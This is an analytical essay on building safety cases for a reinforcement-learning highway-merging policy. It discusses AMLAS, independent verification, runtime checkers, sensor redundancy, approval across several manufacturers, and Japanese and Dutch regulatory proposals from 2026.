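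AMLAS, a method from the University of York, deals with one trained component at a time. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment), each with a pattern for its part of the safety case. The most recent journal account is *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025). The process is demanding; *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, lists 34 pieces of evidence.

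In AMLAS, a sensor fault is one source of wrong inputs to the component. Developers have to predict such inputs and show that the surrounding system would detect them and respond acceptably. For example, if a pedestrian disappears from the camera's output for a few frames, the system can assume that the person is still there.

### A small vehicle that failed the second round of tests

AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data as it acts, so there is no dataset to specify in advance. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.

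They tried this on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 missions) | Independent tests, random starts (500) | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the target | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones, on average | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
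| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed its developers' tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. This is a good reason to keep some tests secret from the people who train a policy.

The example also contains mistakes that a merging policy's safety case could easily repeat. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 missions is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%, so it is weak evidence that the vehicle meets the required minimum of 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the results are averages, and an average of 16 steps can include many missions with more than 20. The formulas for the automated check also swap the codes for reaching the target and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least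 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint, but an assessor would have to read the formulas to notice it.

### Six claims about the merging car

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a car with a policy like the one Shi and colleagues trained. The manufacturer's main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk when it merges on the listed ramps, including when sensor data are wrong. The table splits this claim into six. A demand counts as written if a regulation, standard or published method makes it in general terms, and as inferred if the manufacturer has to derive it. Of these sources, only UN Regulation No. 185 will be law, and only in countries that apply it.

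| Claim | Main evidence | Written demand | Inferred demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The list of faults is complete enough | Hazard analysis, and a reason for every exclusion | UL 4600: address wrong sensor data and justify exclusions | Include faults that affect several cars at once |
| 2. The car detects faults in time | Fault injection with measured detection times | No. 185: detect faults; ISO 26262: set a time limit | Set a time limit for false radio messages too |
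| 3. Undetected errors stay within what the policy tolerates | The largest remaining errors, compared with the errors at which merges start to fail | AMLAS: stay acceptably safe despite wrong inputs | Give a figure for each |
| 4. The fallback doesn't endanger neighbours | Fallbacks started halfway through a merge | No. 185: explain the response to failures | Test neighbours that run the same policy |
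| 5. The policy is safe beside vehicles that don't cooperate | Tests with realistic human drivers | IEEE 2846: make assumptions about other road users | Apply them to a learned policy |
| 6. Field data would expose a mistake | A monitoring plan with alarm thresholds | No. 185 and ISO/TS 5083: monitor vehicles in service | Use data that the fault can't distort |

The first claim is the hardest to defend, because nobody can prove that a list of faults is complete. The merging experiment left out missing and ghost vehicles, and a manufacturer would have to justify that omission under UL 4600. Faults in several cars at once add many more cases. If each of four cars can have one of seven forms of bad data, or none, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations.

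The 95.8% recall of Shi and colleagues' detector isn't enough to support the second claim, because recall doesn't measure delay. The 412 misses in 1,000 merges could be scattered harmlessly, or the detector could have been one step late in about two out of five merges. A safety case should therefore report the distribution of detection times and the share that exceed the limit.

Averages are also a problem for the third claim. The mean and root mean square of the detector's corrected position errors would barely change if four-fifths of the positions were wrong by two metres and the remaining fifth were still wrong by nine. The manufacturer needs to compare the largest errors with those the policy can handle. It can measure what the policy can handle by injecting errors of one metre, two metres and so on, although a policy that copes with nine metres may still fail at four. An objective from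 the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) fits this claim well: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." The objective doesn't specify how inconsistent the inputs may be, so the manufacturer has to decide.

The fourth claim is about neighbouring cars that have learned to expect the merging car to cooperate. If it suddenly stops cooperating and brakes, they may face a situation that their training never included. The claim is weakest when a single cause, such as a jammed radio channel, puts several cars into fallback together, because a test with one failing car and three working ones provides little evidence about that case. UL 4600 allows a safety case for a team of vehicles only if the team doesn't reduce the safety of any one of them. A policy that halved the group's collisions but made the car on the ramp less safe would not qualify, so the manufacturer has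 to report results for each position in the group.

There is almost no evidence for the fifth claim, because all four cars in the experiment ran the learned policy. If a tenth of the cars on the road had the policy and mixed at random with the rest, all four cars in a merge would have it in only one of every 10,000 merges. If half had it, that would rise to one in 16. The policy may have learned to rely on other cars making room, which would be dangerous when a human driver doesn't. Tests with simulated drivers would help, but only to the extent that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

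The sixth claim is easier to support if the manufacturer commits to a prediction. For example, the safety case might predict that the driver behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s² in one merge out of 1,000. A fleet of 1,000 commuters' cars makes 400,000 merges a year, so the manufacturer should see about 15 such events every two weeks. If it sees 30, something is wrong. But the most reliable record of the braking is in the car behind, which may be made by a competitor that has no duty to share it.

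### Trusting the policy or checking it

If the manufacturer relies on the trained policy alone, the evidence consists mostly of counted outcomes. If further training reduced the collision rate of Shi and colleagues' best policy to one in a million merges, demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule would take three million merges without a collision for each kind of fault. At 20 seconds a merge, a thousand computers could simulate three million merges in about 17 hours. That is practical, even after every retraining, but the result would depend entirely on the simulator.

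The alternative is to let the policy propose a merge and have a short, conventional program decide whether to permit it. Imrie and colleagues call such an override "post-shielding", and the safety filters in the merging experiments work similarly. Assessors can then concentrate on this checker, because a strange proposal from the policy may cause a delay but can't cause a merge that the checker forbids.

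A checker needs assumptions about other drivers, and IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, covers "reasonably foreseeable" ones. According to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026), an amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and types of road user. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose values for the assumptions and update them as a situation develops. IEEE warns that following this document doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE argues for formal models because engineers can verify them mathematically.

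For the merging car, suppose the driver behind is faster by Δv, reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes at b, while the merging car keeps its speed. The shortest gap that avoids a collision is

g = ρΔv + Δv²/(2b).

At 20 m/s on the ramp and 30 m/s on the main road, the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² | 27.5 m |
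| The same, but reacts in 2.5 seconds | 37.5 m |
| Reacts in 1.5 seconds but brakes at only 2 m/s² | 40 m |
| As in the first row, but the merging car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² as soon as it has joined | 124 m |

The last row needs a longer formula because both cars are braking. A checker that used that row would reject almost every gap in busy traffic. Weast similarly argues that a car designed to allow for every vehicle ahead braking like a racing car would keep so far back that nobody would want it. Someone has to decide what is reasonable to expect. The checker's advantage is that an assessor can see the chosen numbers and dispute them, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network.

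Suppose the manufacturer adopts the first row and adds ten metres for sensor errors, so the measured gap must be at least 37.5 metres. If the sensors overstate the gap by nine metres, the shortest true gap that the checker permits is 28.5 metres, which is still enough. But a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would then have only 3.5 metres left in which to lose 10 m/s, and would hit the merging car. The margin covers either the sensor error or the inattentive driver, but not both, and this collision would not show up in a safety case that treats the two separately.

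### The same faulty sensors

The checker gets its distances from the same sensors as the policy, so if the lidar overstates a gap by 20 metres, or the other car is missing from the list, the checker will approve a dangerous merge. Weast advocates a checker of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and accepts that it needs accurate positions and speeds.

Weast proposes two independent sensing systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive with alone. Weast multiplies their failure rates, as in the earlier lidar and radar example, and gets one double failure in 100 million hours. Shared causes weaken this argument, and so do long-lasting failures. Multiplying the two hourly rates works if a failure lasts about an hour. A camera dazzled by the sun recovers within minutes, but a biased lidar stays biased until someone notices. If failures last T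 hours on average, double failures begin at a rate of about 2λ²T, where λ is the failure rate of each system. With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and T = 500 hours, that is once in 100,000 hours, or a thousand times Weast's rate. The car therefore has to compare the two systems whenever both detect the same vehicle, so that a bias lasts for one trip rather than months.

One of Weast's rules is to be cautious where visibility is limited. The checker could apply this rule to missing information by requiring the sensors to confirm that enough of the road is empty, instead of looking for a car on the list. If a barrier hides everything more than 20 metres back, the checker assumes that a fast car is just beyond that point and refuses the merge. This is a good defence against dead sensors, lost messages and blocked views, but not against a sensor that wrongly confirms that an occupied stretch of road is empty.

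Even with shared sensors, the checker prevents the collisions that the policy would cause with correct data, provided the checker's assumptions hold. It also makes the third claim much easier to test, because the manufacturer only has to find out how often the measured gap is more than ten metres too long, rather than which errors a neural network tolerates. For approval, using the checker looks clearly better than trusting the policy. The checker does reduce traffic flow, and the manufacturer should train the policy with it switched on, because otherwise neighbouring cars would not have learned how to respond when a car abandons a merge.

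### One policy in several manufacturers' cars

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, all four cars used the same network with identical weights. On a real ramp, the cars may come from different manufacturers, and an authority approves one vehicle type at a time. UL 4600 would allow a safety case for the whole team, but no authority approves teams. Under ISO/TS 5083, the user of another automated vehicle counts as another road user. One car's safety case therefore treats its neighbours' behaviour as an external assumption, even if they run the same software.

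Suppose three manufacturers each have two versions of the policy on the road. Four cars can then meet in 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements of versions. If one manufacturer replaces one of its versions, the 671 arrangements that include it change. No manufacturer is responsible for testing them all, and each would need its competitors' software to do so.

Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions the usual definition of a safety case as showing that a system is safe "in a given operating environment", because real environments change and nobody can define them completely. For a cooperative policy, that environment includes the software in neighbouring cars. A competitor's update can therefore make the safety case for an unchanged car outdated.

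Britain's proposal to consider approving an ADS separately from the vehicle might help if every manufacturer bought the same policy from one supplier. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the British paper suggests shared requirements for safety management, with validation still done in vehicles. A simpler solution under the present rules is to require each car to be safe whatever policy nearby cars use, with a checker that assumes they won't cooperate. Cooperation would then only make traffic smoother. Some of the time savings researchers hope for would disappear, but each manufacturer could defend its own safety case.

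### Retraining and two proposals from October 2026

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in any situation, even those it handled well before. European Union law requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risks throughout its lifetime, so the evidence at approval is not enough. ISO/TS 5083 covers change management during operation, and in Imrie and colleagues' method, developers return to earlier stages when a requirement fails. But no document specifies which old results still apply to a retrained cooperative policy. If the system uses a checker, the proof of the checker's formula remains valid as long as the formula and its assumptions stay the same, but developers have to collect new results on how neighbours react to the policy.

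Japan's proposal of 2 October concerns end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan sees benefits such as flexible responses and less dependence on detailed maps. It worries that outsiders can't see how the model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the UN drafting group to identify the issues, discuss them along with possible specific requirements, and then consider amendments. That order is sensible, but it produces no requirements yet. A cooperative policy would make behaviour even harder to reproduce and the causes of accidents harder to find. To reproduce a failed merge, investigators would need the observations and software versions of all four cars.

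The Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System" on 22 October. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as an organisational layer alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would examine how a manufacturer handles data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The Netherlands wants to avoid test procedures for particular AI products and having to re-approve every updated model.

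This would make frequent retraining practical, since an authority could hardly repeat a full approval every few weeks. But a sound process can still produce an unsafe policy. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle went through an orderly process and passed its developers' tests, and only the independent team's targeted missions exposed the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to allow updates without a new approval only if the retrained policy passes a set of merges with injected faults, including some that its developers haven't seen. The neighbouring cars in these merges would run other manufacturers' current policies.
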